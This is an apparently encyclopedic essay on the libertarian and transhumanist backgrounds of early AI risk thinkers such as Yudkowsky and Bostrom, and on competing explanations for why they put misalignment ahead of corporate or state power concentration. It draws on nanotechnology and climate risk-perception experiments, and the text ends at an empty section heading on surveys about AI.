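# Libertarian and transhumanist politics of early AI risk thinkers and their choice of threat model

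## Who the early AI risk thinkers were and what is disputed about their politics

Concern about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) became an organized field through a few magazines, email lists and institutes that technology enthusiasts, mostly in the United States and Britain, ran from the late 1980s on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, who both argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. Both came up through these circles, where most people were transhumanists, who want technology to extend human life and abilities radically, and many were libertarians, who want the state to do very little.

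The worry about superhuman AI predates these circles. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any human could design still better machines, and in 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. Members of these circles argued over such claims every day, and some later founded organizations to act on them. Critics think the circles' libertarian politics led members to fear the machine and overlook the companies that would own it. Others think the politics had little influence on this, or should have pushed members the other way.

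### The circles, 1988 to 2009

In 1988 two graduate students, Max More and Tom W. Bell, brought out the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, had coined the title word as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reports that the first issue listed libertarian politics among the topics the magazine would promote, and that in 1991 it ran an essay by Bell on law that private firms would produce in place of the state. The Extropy Institute, a non-profit, followed. It dates from 1990 according to the Extropy Institute's *Support our future*, the letter of 2006 in which its president announced its closure, and from 1992 according to both Hughes and Bostrom's *a history of transhumanist thought*. (The gap may only be the one between starting work and filing the papers.)

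Bostrom thought the Extropy Institute's email list, which opened in 1991, was perhaps the most important thing it ran. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, began with about 130,000 messages that some 2,000 people wrote over roughly eight years. Its maker later added the list that replaced the original, which brought the archive to about 256,000 messages spanning twenty years.

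The institute's official politics softened over time. The Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* (1997) lists "Self-Ownership" and "Spontaneous Order" among the principles members affirm. Spontaneous order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for order that arises when many people deal freely and nobody designs the outcome. In 2000, More replaced that principle with "Open Society", which opposes authoritarian control and favors decentralized power. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, says the institute formally avoided any political philosophy while attracting supporters with a libertarian bent. That description fits the institute's last years better than its early ones. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan 1995), a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*, described the Extropians as libertarians who wanted to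 privatise the oceans and the air.

The cypherpunks formed in 1992, when Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, and Eric Hughes began gathering cryptographers, programmers and hackers around San Francisco. They wanted everyone to have strong encryption so that governments could not read private messages, and they fought the Clipper Chip, a US government plan that would have given officials copies of the decryption keys. May called his own politics crypto-anarchy. Ramiro and de Queiroz (2022) stress in *Cypherpunk* that members of the group's email list ranged from anarcho-capitalists to socialists, though they also cite research that found the community mostly libertarian. The cypherpunks' main opponent was the state, but David Chaum, the cryptographer whose 1985 article inspired the movement, had warned of a "dossier society" in which computers would infer people's habits from their ordinary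 purchases, which companies record.

The next transhumanist organization, the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), endorsed no party or platform in its founding declaration. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) told the Extropians list in October that he was about to meet the British philosopher David Pearce to plan a transhumanist association. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) invited the same list on 2 February to join the WTA, whose stated aim was to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline and make the public aware of the risks of new technology as well as the benefits. The founding declaration also acknowledged that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might drive intelligent life extinct. Hughes contrasts this with the Extropians, who he says dismissed such concerns. He was not neutral, since he became the association's secretary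 and wanted a more democratic transhumanism. The association took the name Humanity+ in 2008, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*.

The first organization devoted to advanced AI came from the same list. On 1 September 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), then nineteen, asked the Extropians in *History of ExI and Foresight?* how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had found their founders, money and volunteers. The next year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The original name refers to the singularity, a predicted moment when self-improving AI transforms the world very quickly. The institute was founded to build such an AI, and safety became its main focus only later.

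In 2005 Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where academics studied human extinction until the university closed it in 2024. In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a discussion site about rational thinking and AI that grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Other groups later took up the subject. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, which began in 2014 with scientists and company heads among its founders and advisers.

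### Who belonged to which

Eight people recur in arguments about the politics of early AI risk.

| Person | Work | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| Max More | British-born philosopher; wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism in 1990 | Co-founder of the Extropians; contributor to the WTA's founding documents |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Writer on AI; coined "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence with benevolence as a design goal | Extropians list, Singularity Institute, LessWrong |
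| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher; author of *Superintelligence* (2014) | Extropians list, WTA, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Robin Hanson | American economist; early advocate of betting markets as a way to forecast | Extropians list, *Overcoming Bias*, Future of Humanity Institute (as an associate) |
| Eric Drexler | American engineer; his *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed machines that build things atom by atom | Foresight Institute (co-founder), speaker at the Extropians' 1994 conference, later the Future of Humanity Institute |
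| Anders Sandberg | Swedish neuroscientist; founder of Aleph, a Swedish transhumanist group | Extropians list, WTA, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Wei Dai | Computer engineer; proposed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998 | Extropians list, cypherpunks, LessWrong |
| Hal Finney | American programmer; early developer of the encryption program PGP | Extropians list, cypherpunks, LessWrong |

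These people also published in the same issues of *Extropy*. Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists the contents of a 1993 issue, which included articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Finney, who wrote about electronic cash as a protection for privacy. Another issue ran a forum on automated police and defense systems, with Hanson, Finney and Drexler among the contributors.

Membership is weak evidence of anyone's politics, though. Bostrom recalls that the list and conferences also drew people who liked futuristic ideas "but who were not necessarily joiners", and Hughes, who had little patience with the Extropians, singles out Bostrom and Sandberg as politically open-minded. "Libertarian" describes the milieu, but whether it describes a given member has to be settled case by case.

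### The terms of the argument

Libertarians hold that people own themselves and what they acquire by voluntary exchange, and that force is wrong except against force. They disagree about how much government should remain. Some favor a minimal state that provides police, courts, an army and little else. Anarcho-capitalists would abolish the state and leave protection and law to competing firms. After a burglary, the victim would call the police under a minimal state but a security company under anarcho-capitalism. That company would pursue the burglar and, if the burglar also had a security company, settle the case before an arbitrator whom both companies accept. David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, the standard statement of anarcho-capitalism, was on the reading list that More attached to the Extropian principles.

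The two camps also tend to agree that a firm does not wrong anyone merely by growing rich from selling things people chose to buy. Socialists and many liberals would dispute this view, which matters a great deal for AI.

Transhumanism is separate from libertarianism, and people of almost any politics can hold it. More's 1990 definition refers to philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition", meaning a state beyond present biological limits on things such as lifespan and intelligence. Sandberg observed in 1994 that people attach transhumanism to whatever political views they already have. Extropianism combined transhumanism with libertarianism.

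A threat model is an account of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and by what steps. People who seem to disagree about how much to worry about AI often have different threat models.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the best-known illustration, a company asks a very capable system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system becomes too clever for its owners to stop and turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. It does this without malice, because it can use their atoms. Bostrom made the example famous, but both Sandberg and Yudkowsky say they may have thought of it first, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of a reunion debate among old members of the Extropians list.

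Power concentration means that a small group of people, a company or a state gains control that others can no longer check. This can happen even if the AI works exactly as its makers intended. Today, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs the help of thousands of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If obedient AI systems did their work, the president would no longer need their cooperation.

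Structural power comes from ownership, markets and institutions, and can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose every employer in an industry replaces staff with AI because its competitors are doing so. Some years later, a few firms own nearly everything that earns an income, and the former staff can't strike because nobody needs their labor.

Published definitions often combine the last two. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, takes its wording from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology catalogue of risks, which defines power centralization as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups" and lists greater inequality as one of its results. This definition covers both the president and the industry, so it is too broad for a dispute about libertarians, because a libertarian could be horrified by the president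 and have no objection to the industry.

A person can take more than one threat model seriously. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The passage counts among the worst catastrophes a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's, or by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic's own staff. The dispute over the early thinkers is about why they put misalignment first and gave other threats less attention.

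### What the dispute is about

Critics argue that libertarian politics led these writers to overlook corporate and structural power (the neglect reading). They reason that a libertarian looks for danger in governments and sees a company as one party to a voluntary deal, and so worries about the AI itself but not the company that owns it. The complaint goes back at least to *superlative summary* (2007), an exchange on the blog of Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism. In it, a defender of AI risk work conceded that libertarian ideologues were common and frustrating in transhumanist circles, but did not share their views and so had little interest in attacks on them.

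On the wariness reading, the same politics should have had the opposite effect, making libertarians among the first to warn about power concentration. Libertarians distrust anyone with unchecked power to coerce others, and an AI that could replace soldiers, police and tax collectors would be the strongest instrument of coercion ever built. The cypherpunks had spent the 1990s worrying about a smaller version of this problem. If libertarians weren't early to warn about it, something other than their libertarianism must explain why.

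A third answer, the technical reading, leaves politics out. If an AI can improve itself until it outstrips everyone, and nobody knows how to give it the goals they want, it hardly matters whether a state, a company or a charity builds it, because the builder loses control like everyone else. A socialist who accepted these premises would also put misalignment first. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) attributes roughly this view to MIRI, in which those who control a superintelligence gain immense but short-lived power, and the systems themselves hold power in the long run.

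Much of the study of AI catastrophe began on an email list whose sponsor had self-ownership among its principles, though it could have begun in computer science departments or among arms-control experts. Transhumanism may be enough to explain this without politics, since people who expected superintelligence soon were the most likely to ask what it might do to them. It is less clear that transhumanism can explain why early thinkers treated states and companies differently, if the critics are right that they did. The belief that superintelligence would escape any owner gives no reason to worry more about government owners than corporate ones. That belief also doesn't settle what to do about the danger. Yudkowsky's first step was to found a private institute that would build a benevolent superintelligence itself.

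Politics can't fully explain their choice of threat model either. At the reunion debate in January 2026, More stressed the danger of *not* building advanced AI, arguing that aging will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb the data centers of countries that broke it.

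## What each reading of their politics predicts

The neglect and wariness readings both start from the libertarian dislike of coercion. They part over what a libertarian counts as coercion.

### From free trade to the dangerous machine

A good version of the neglect reading doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. It needs only a sincere person who holds ordinary libertarian views and reasons from them:

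1. Coercion means force or the threat of it. The state is by far its largest user, since it taxes, conscripts and imprisons people who never agreed to any of this.
2. Trade is voluntary, so a company that grows enormous by it has wronged nobody.
3. A company's size is therefore no threat in itself. If it treats its customers badly, competitors will take them.
4. This person now asks what could go wrong if a private lab builds a superintelligence. The lab's owners don't come to mind, because on these premises an owner who harms people is an exception, a criminal or a fool. That leaves the machine, which respects nobody's rights and fears no competitor.
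5. The remedy follows from the threat. Somebody must work out how to give the machine better goals, and nobody needs to regulate, tax or break up the lab.

If one company's AI did most of a country's legal, medical and office work, a libertarian who reasons this way would see millions of satisfied customers, while a critic would see people who can't stop using the product because nobody can earn a living without it.

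But libertarianism alone doesn't lead to step 4. A libertarian could stop at step 3 and conclude that AI is no danger to anyone. To fear AI itself, a person must also believe that it will be extremely powerful and hard to control, which is a belief about technology. So the neglect reading can explain why someone's threat model leaves out companies, but not why it includes misalignment.

### The critics, 1995 to 2026

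The oldest part of the argument concerns the state. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) argued that anti-statism had brought together former hippies and free-market conservatives on the American West Coast. The hippie left disliked the government for funding the military, the right disliked it for interfering with markets, and neither said much about private wealth. Barbrook and Cameron also thought this politics rested on bad history. Taxpayers had funded the early internet and much of California's technology industry, and when Japanese firms threatened to take over the microchip market, libertarian computer executives happily joined a state-sponsored cartel.

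In the longer version of their essay, Barbrook and Cameron mention the Extropians twice, as a cult whose members fantasize about leaving their bodies to become machines. They don't discuss catastrophic AI risk. They think AI research reflects a wish for a loyal slave to replace human servants who might rebel, and anyone with that wish expects AI to obey. Their essay therefore supports the early steps of the neglect reading but counts against step 4. On their account, libertarian technologists would have been optimistic about AI, which fits Max More much better than Yudkowsky.

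Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism, made the charge directly to transhumanists. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (Amor Mundi, 2007), he objected that they preferred "technofixes over engagement with structural social problems" and that established elites could easily use their ideas. He agreed that the groups were marginal but studied them as undiluted versions of mainstream opinion, just as David Friedman's anarcho-capitalism shows plainly what many free-market politicians believe in a weaker form.

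Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, explained that talk of "technology" advancing or threatening us hides the owners, because there are only particular machines that particular people pay for and control. He borrowed the point from C. S. Lewis, who wrote that what we call man's power over nature is a power some men hold and may or may not share. Carrico distrusted sentences like "AI may destroy humanity," which mention a technology and a species but no company. He also thought that faster chips were about as likely to produce a superintelligence as a growing pile of abacuses. That view has aged badly, and it made it easier for him to look for political and psychological reasons why anyone worried, but his point about vocabulary doesn't depend on it.

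*Minsky Thensky* (2016), a post on Amor Mundi, attacked the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as a libertarian who wanted no ethical limits on research. Carrico's most direct evidence, though, concerns Yudkowsky. That same month, Carrico annotated a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky about meeting investors and chief executives. Yudkowsky found them "visibly much smarter than average mortals" and happier, but admitted that the sample was cherry-picked. Carrico attributed this view to a lack of training in structural critique. The essay shows that Yudkowsky admired the people who would own advanced AI, but the passages Carrico quotes are about talent, not what such people might do with a superintelligence.

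The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives the clearest version of the idea that fear of the machine takes the place of fear of the company. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this plausible because their own companies already pursued one goal without asking whether it was a good idea. He found it ironic that people wanted to make AI "friendly" when society had never managed to make Facebook or Amazon serve the public good, and he supposed that designing a friendly AI was more fun than regulating an industry. He worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon. He did not think the fear of AI was a trick to distract the public from this, since Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain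 from such a trick, was complacent about AI.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepted that companies resemble superintelligences, because both pursue a goal without caring about other things people value. But he pointed out that the likeness between stars and fusion power plants is no evidence against fusion power. He also thought anyone could "prove" projection about anything, and gave the mock example that famous physicists imagined black holes because they drew funding away from the humanities. He added that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago, before Silicon Valley took it up.

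Alexander is right that Chiang gave no reason to think superintelligence safe. The point about geography works against Chiang, who wrote about Musk and Bill Gates, but it doesn't rule out the neglect reading, because the Extropians list carried libertarian ideas to people wherever they lived. One reader who commented under the reply combined the two positions, arguing that companies that want money above all are the most likely to build a runaway AI, so making society less subservient to profit is part of making AI safe.

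David Golumbia, an American professor of English, made the claim about companies more generally. His 2013 Jacobin article *Cyberlibertarians' Digital Deletion of the Left* described cyberlibertarianism, the belief that computers will set people free if governments keep out of the way, and named Barbrook and Cameron among those who had identified it. He wrote that its adherents "refuse to construe corporate power on the same order as governmental power". As evidence, he pointed to their enthusiasm for tools that help people escape the state, such as the encryption program PGP. He also noted that Google had backed their campaign against two US copyright bills.

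Golumbia believed that many people spread these ideas without knowing it, which made his theory very hard to test. His last book, *Cyberlibertarianism* (2024), defines the outlook as a belief that digital technology is or should be beyond democratic oversight, according to Publishers Weekly. In *David Golumbia’s Cyberlibertarianism*, a reviewer for the journal *Logos* complained that Golumbia had put Facebook and Google under the same label as cypherpunks, the American Civil Liberties Union and anyone who supports encryption. The reviewer also pointed out that if cyberlibertarians always hide their real politics, a critic never has to read what they wrote. No account of the early AI risk thinkers could work that way, because their writings are the main evidence.

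Critics have since turned to a wider group. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group several movements under the acronym TESCREAL in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and Davis (2021) argued in *Whose Singularity?* that talk of the singularity helps establish the business corporation as the seat of social authority. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) ask why Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman, Silicon Valley billionaires they call right-wing libertarians, all like the novels of the socialist Iain M. Banks. These men own or run some of the largest technology companies. Self-interest could explain why an owner plays down the power of owners, but it explains much less about someone who posted to an email list in 1996 and owned no such company.

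A milder form of the complaint comes from inside the rationalist community around LessWrong. Some members regret that so few thinkers on the economic left have taken up Yudkowsky's arguments, and suspect that LessWrong's enthusiasm for capitalism is partly to blame. One has wondered whether to write that capital and capitalism, and not only AI researchers and companies, may disempower humanity, but hesitates because Soviet or Chinese institutions would probably do no better. This critic accepts the danger from misalignment and still thinks the community's politics narrowed its view, so a person can hold the neglect reading without believing that superintelligence is a fantasy.

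### Why libertarians might have seen it first

Libertarians can answer that they think about power more than anyone. When Golumbia's 2013 essay appeared, Reason's *Lefties Contemplate the Pain of "Cyberlibertarianism"* mocked the left in its headline for wanting a centralized world where it could manage people's choices. Several ideas familiar to the Extropians give libertarians reason to fear an AI under one authority.

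One is Hayek's. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on lies scattered among millions of people, who know which machine is idle or which customer is about to leave. No planner can collect it all. Prices do the work instead: if tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users everywhere economize without needing to know why. A follower of Hayek should distrust any plan to let one superintelligence arrange the world, because the plan would shut down the process that reveals what people want. (The same person might decide that no single machine could ever know enough to get that far, and stop worrying.)

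Public choice theory, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), assumes that voters and officials pursue their own interests much as shoppers and traders do. On this view, a government with superhuman AI is a group of self-interested people with an extraordinary tool. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to capture the agencies that regulate them. A libertarian who applies Stigler's argument to AI is suspicious of a large lab that asks for regulation, since the rules may keep smaller rivals out, but also opposes rules that might restrain the lab.

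The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Even libertarians who accept a minimal state don't want that monopoly to pass to a ruler who no longer needs soldiers and police to cooperate. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if firms competed to sell protection, one would come to dominate each territory and would amount to a state. Nozick thought this could happen without violating anyone's rights, but a reader who found the story less comforting could put an AI company in the place of the protection firm.

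### Which kind of power

The neglect and wariness readings can both be true of one person. Someone who is wary of governments but gives companies the benefit of the doubt would write at length about a dictator with AI and never mention a monopolist with it. Golumbia's cyberlibertarian fits this description almost exactly.

Because of that overlap, libertarianism can be used to explain either outcome: it could have made the early thinkers wary of concentrated power, or kept them from seeing its danger. It therefore explains very little until supporters of this reading say which kind of power they mean.

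| Who gains power through AI, and how | What libertarian premises should do to the worry |
|---|---|
| A government uses AI to watch and police its citizens | Strengthen it |
| A company uses AI to take control by force | Strengthen it once force appears, though the company's earlier growth raises no alarm |
| A company comes to own most of a country's AI by selling the better product | Weaken it |
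| A whole industry replaces its staff, and income goes to whoever owns the AI | Weaken it most, since nobody coerced anyone |

On either reading, we should expect libertarians to worry about the government. The neglect reading is about companies that become dominant through sales and industries that nobody steers, which are mostly cases of structural power. It is less clear whether the wariness reading covers a company that turns to force. If it implies that libertarians should have foreseen this threat, silence about it would count against the reading. If not, the wariness reading covers only governments and barely conflicts with the critics' claims.

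### What to look for

The technical reading competes with both, and the three lead to different expectations about four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Neglect reading | Wariness reading | Technical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Authors warn about states and about the AI, seldom about companies that own it; their remedies leave ownership alone | Authors warn early and often that a state, or a company with the means of force, could use AI to rule | Authors seldom dwell on any owner, and explain that no owner would keep control |
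| Comparisons between people | With technical beliefs equal, libertarians mention corporate power less than socialists do | With technical beliefs equal, libertarians mention tyranny more than others do | People with the same technical beliefs agree whatever their politics |
| Changes over time | Someone who gives up libertarianism starts to write about companies | Libertarians turn to power concentration as soon as usable AI looks near | Threat models change after technical news, such as signs that AI improves gradually and obeys its makers |
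| Surveys | Libertarians rate corporate concentration lower than others do | Libertarians rate AI tyranny higher than others do | Beliefs about speed and control predict the ranking, and politics adds little |

The most useful texts are those in which someone asked an early thinker directly about companies, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard asked Yudkowsky in 2003, because an author who never mentions companies may have been writing about something else.

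Comparing only people who hold the same technical beliefs can hide the influence of politics. Suppose libertarians are quicker than others to believe that one private project could race ahead of the rest of the world. If politics affects their choice of threat model through that belief, the comparison will show that politics makes no difference, and the technical reading will seem complete when it isn't. Avoiding this mistake requires evidence about why people came to hold their technical beliefs, ideally from before they had a threat model.

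### An example with invented numbers

Some evidence distinguishes between the readings much better than other evidence does. The calculation below uses invented probabilities to illustrate why, starting with a one-in-three chance that each reading is the main explanation.

Two essays might turn up in an archive. In one, from the 1990s, a libertarian writing about government and new technology warns of tyranny. In the other, the author treats a company that owns a powerful AI as a danger.

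| | Neglect | Wariness | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that the essay on government warns of tyranny | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Probability after finding the warning | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Chance that the essay on company-owned AI treats the company as a danger | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Probability after finding that it does | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Probability after finding that it doesn't | 45% | 20% | 35% |

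Each reading's new probability is its starting probability times the chance of the find under that reading, divided by the sum of these products for all three readings. The starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel out. For the essay on government, the wariness reading gets 0.9 / (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8), or 36%.

The warning against tyranny barely helps us choose between the readings, since libertarians warn against governments whatever explains their views on AI. Even a hundred such warnings would mostly confirm that the writers were libertarians. The essay on company-owned AI is useful evidence whether or not it expresses alarm about the company, because such alarm is likely on the wariness reading and unlikely on the neglect reading.

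These results depend on the 60% chance, under the wariness reading, that an essay treats the company as a danger. That figure assumes that a wary libertarian would worry about companies as well as governments. If the reading covers only governments and the chance falls to 20%, such an essay would leave the neglect reading at 17%, the wariness reading at 33% and the technical reading at 50%. The essay would then favor a different explanation.

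With the original numbers, three essays on company-owned AI that all treat the company as harmless would raise the neglect reading to 64% and lower the wariness reading to 6%, provided the authors had reached their views separately. Members of the Extropians list read each other every day, so three such essays from the list might be little stronger evidence than one.

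## Experiments on how political outlook shapes the risks people see

The neglect and wariness readings both assume that a person's politics affects which dangers they take seriously. Researchers have tested this assumption on the American public, mostly with climate change, nuclear power and guns, but also with nanotechnology, which the Extropians discussed alongside AI.

### What people made of nanotechnology

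Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, led much of this work. He and his colleagues use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to adopt the beliefs about a risk that best fit their values. Someone who admires business finds it hard to accept that factories are poisoning a river, because that would justify restricting the factories, while someone who blames business for inequality accepts it easily.

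Kahan's group places people on two scales. One runs from individualist to communitarian, based on how much weight they give individual interests over collective ones. The other runs from hierarchical, where people value clear lines of authority, to egalitarian. Splitting each scale in the middle gives four types.

*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment with 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and cheaper energy, and one on its risks, such as invisible spying devices and harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated the balance from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

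| Average rating | Definition only | Benefits and risks as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The overall average barely changed because the groups moved in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians differed by 0.08 of a point when given only a definition, and by 0.24 in the other direction after reading the same two paragraphs. The researchers published the result in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

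The shifts were small, at 0.16 of a point on a four-point scale for each group. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make one easier to detect. Even the egalitarian communitarians still rated the benefits slightly above the risks on average.

It also isn't obvious which row the Extropians belong in. They were individualists, but they wanted to replace the state with private contracts and had little regard for traditional authority. If they were closer to the egalitarian individualists, they belong with the group that moved least, by 0.04.

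A side result may matter more for the early AI risk thinkers. Among people who had already heard something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, against 47% of the others. Kahan and colleagues don't think that learning about it made people favorable, because those people also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography. Individualists were more likely both to play down such risks and to have read about a new technology. Similarly, an individualist temperament may have drawn people on the Extropians list to both libertarianism and optimistic beliefs about what technology could do. Their politics and their technical beliefs would then go together without either causing the other.

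### The same technology in different hands

A later experiment comes closer to the dispute about companies and states. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) describe it, along with two earlier ones, in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*. About 1,600 Americans each read one of four versions of an invented newspaper story. All four gave the same balanced account of nanotechnology's risks and benefits, but each stressed a different use of the technology in its headline and its opening and closing paragraphs.

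When the story stressed consumer goods, 49% of white men with hierarchical and individualist values agreed that the risks of nanotechnology were likely to be large. When it stressed how nanotechnology could help the government monitor industrial pollution, 62% agreed. About 60% of egalitarian communitarians agreed in both cases.

These men feared a technology more when the government used it. This is roughly what we would expect from Golumbia's complaint that cyberlibertarians don't judge corporate power the way they judge government power. The evidence is thin, though. Only 79 such men read the consumer story and 76 the pollution story, so the gap comes to about ten people. The government in the story was also checking factories, which is very different from using AI to rule.

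Another version of the story described nanotechnology that would protect the country against biological and chemical weapons. The researchers expected individualists to react badly, because governments have often used such emergencies to restrict liberty, and expected hierarchical people to approve. That split did not appear. Egalitarian communitarians were more alarmed, rating the risk at 3.36 on a six-point scale, against 2.99 for hierarchical and individualist white men, which is the opposite of what would support the wariness reading.

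The researchers were also wrong about the fourth version, about firms that would make money by cleaning up the environment. They expected it to reassure both sides, but it reassured neither. They concluded that the effects of framing were still largely unpredictable, which is a good reason not to rely on any single version.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University proposed a more specific mechanism in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They argued that people often deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions, and may not be much bothered by the problem itself. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to deal with the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax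 or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

Liberals did the same with crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen after reading a proposal to fight them by loosening gun laws.

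A 33-point gap is very large for this kind of experiment, and Campbell and Kay's three experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each. Even the largest sample, divided by party and by policy, leaves fewer than fifty people per group on average. Large effects found in groups that small often shrink in bigger studies.

Later experiments have found an effect in the same direction. *Not My Pandemic* reports an experiment with 438 Americans in which conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when the text they read highlighted government regulation. In *Solution spillover*, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four experiments on how attaching a solution to an issue changes how important the issue seems. They found that a disliked solution can push people away from an issue and that a welcome one can draw them to it, which they call solution attraction.

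A related line of research has done worse in replication. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records a failed attempt by Voit and colleagues (2026) to repeat a well-known result on climate messages. Across two studies, appeals that drew on conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. These studies varied the moral language but not the proposed remedy, so they don't refute Campbell and Kay. They are still a reason for caution about findings that a short text can change minds on climate.

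The best guide to the size of the effect is probably a larger experiment by Kahan's group, reported in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015). It included about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England, who all judged the same article reporting that climate change would be worse than scientists had thought. Beforehand, one group read a news story in which scientists called for stricter limits on emissions, another read that scientists wanted more investment in geoengineering (large machines that would cool the planet or take carbon dioxide out of the air), and a control group read about traffic lights.

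*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, the working paper for this experiment, reports that hierarchical individualists found the article more credible after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. The difference was 0.17 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of all the participants to about the 57th percentile. Egalitarian communitarians found it less credible, by 0.20 of a standard deviation. The two sides were still about as far apart as in the group that had read about traffic lights. The geoengineering story changed how people judged the article but had little effect on what they already believed, and the gap between the two sides over how dangerous climate change is did not narrow significantly.

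Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment rested on a false premise because its text misdescribed the science of geoengineering. That matters a lot to anyone who wants to use geoengineering to win over climate sceptics, but less here, because people can be drawn to a remedy whether or not it would work.

### From ten-minute surveys to specialists

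The people in these experiments were very different from the early AI risk thinkers. In the 2006 study, 53% of those who read only a definition of nanotechnology had never heard of it, and the questionnaire took about ten minutes. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few dozen others argued about superintelligence in writing for decades, against opponents who knew the subject.

Experiments on beginners can't show how long study changed the influence of early AI risk thinkers' politics. It could have weakened that influence, since a bad argument is harder to keep up under regular criticism from clever people, or strengthened it, since practiced arguers find it easier to defend what they would like to be true.

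These experiments also provide little evidence about any one person's views. A group's average can shift by 0.17 of a standard deviation when most of its members haven't changed their minds. Even if every libertarian on the Extropians list had been influenced in the same way, that would be a weak basis for explaining why Wei Dai or Hal Finney thought what they did.

Kahan and Rejeski report another nanotechnology experiment, in which fictional experts argued for and against the technology. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that expert took. On a mailing list where most of the respected contributors were libertarian, members could have adopted a threat model this way without reasoning from libertarian premises. The same experiment suggests a limit to this effect, because people with different values disagreed less when they saw experts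 like themselves on both sides.

### Surveys about AI

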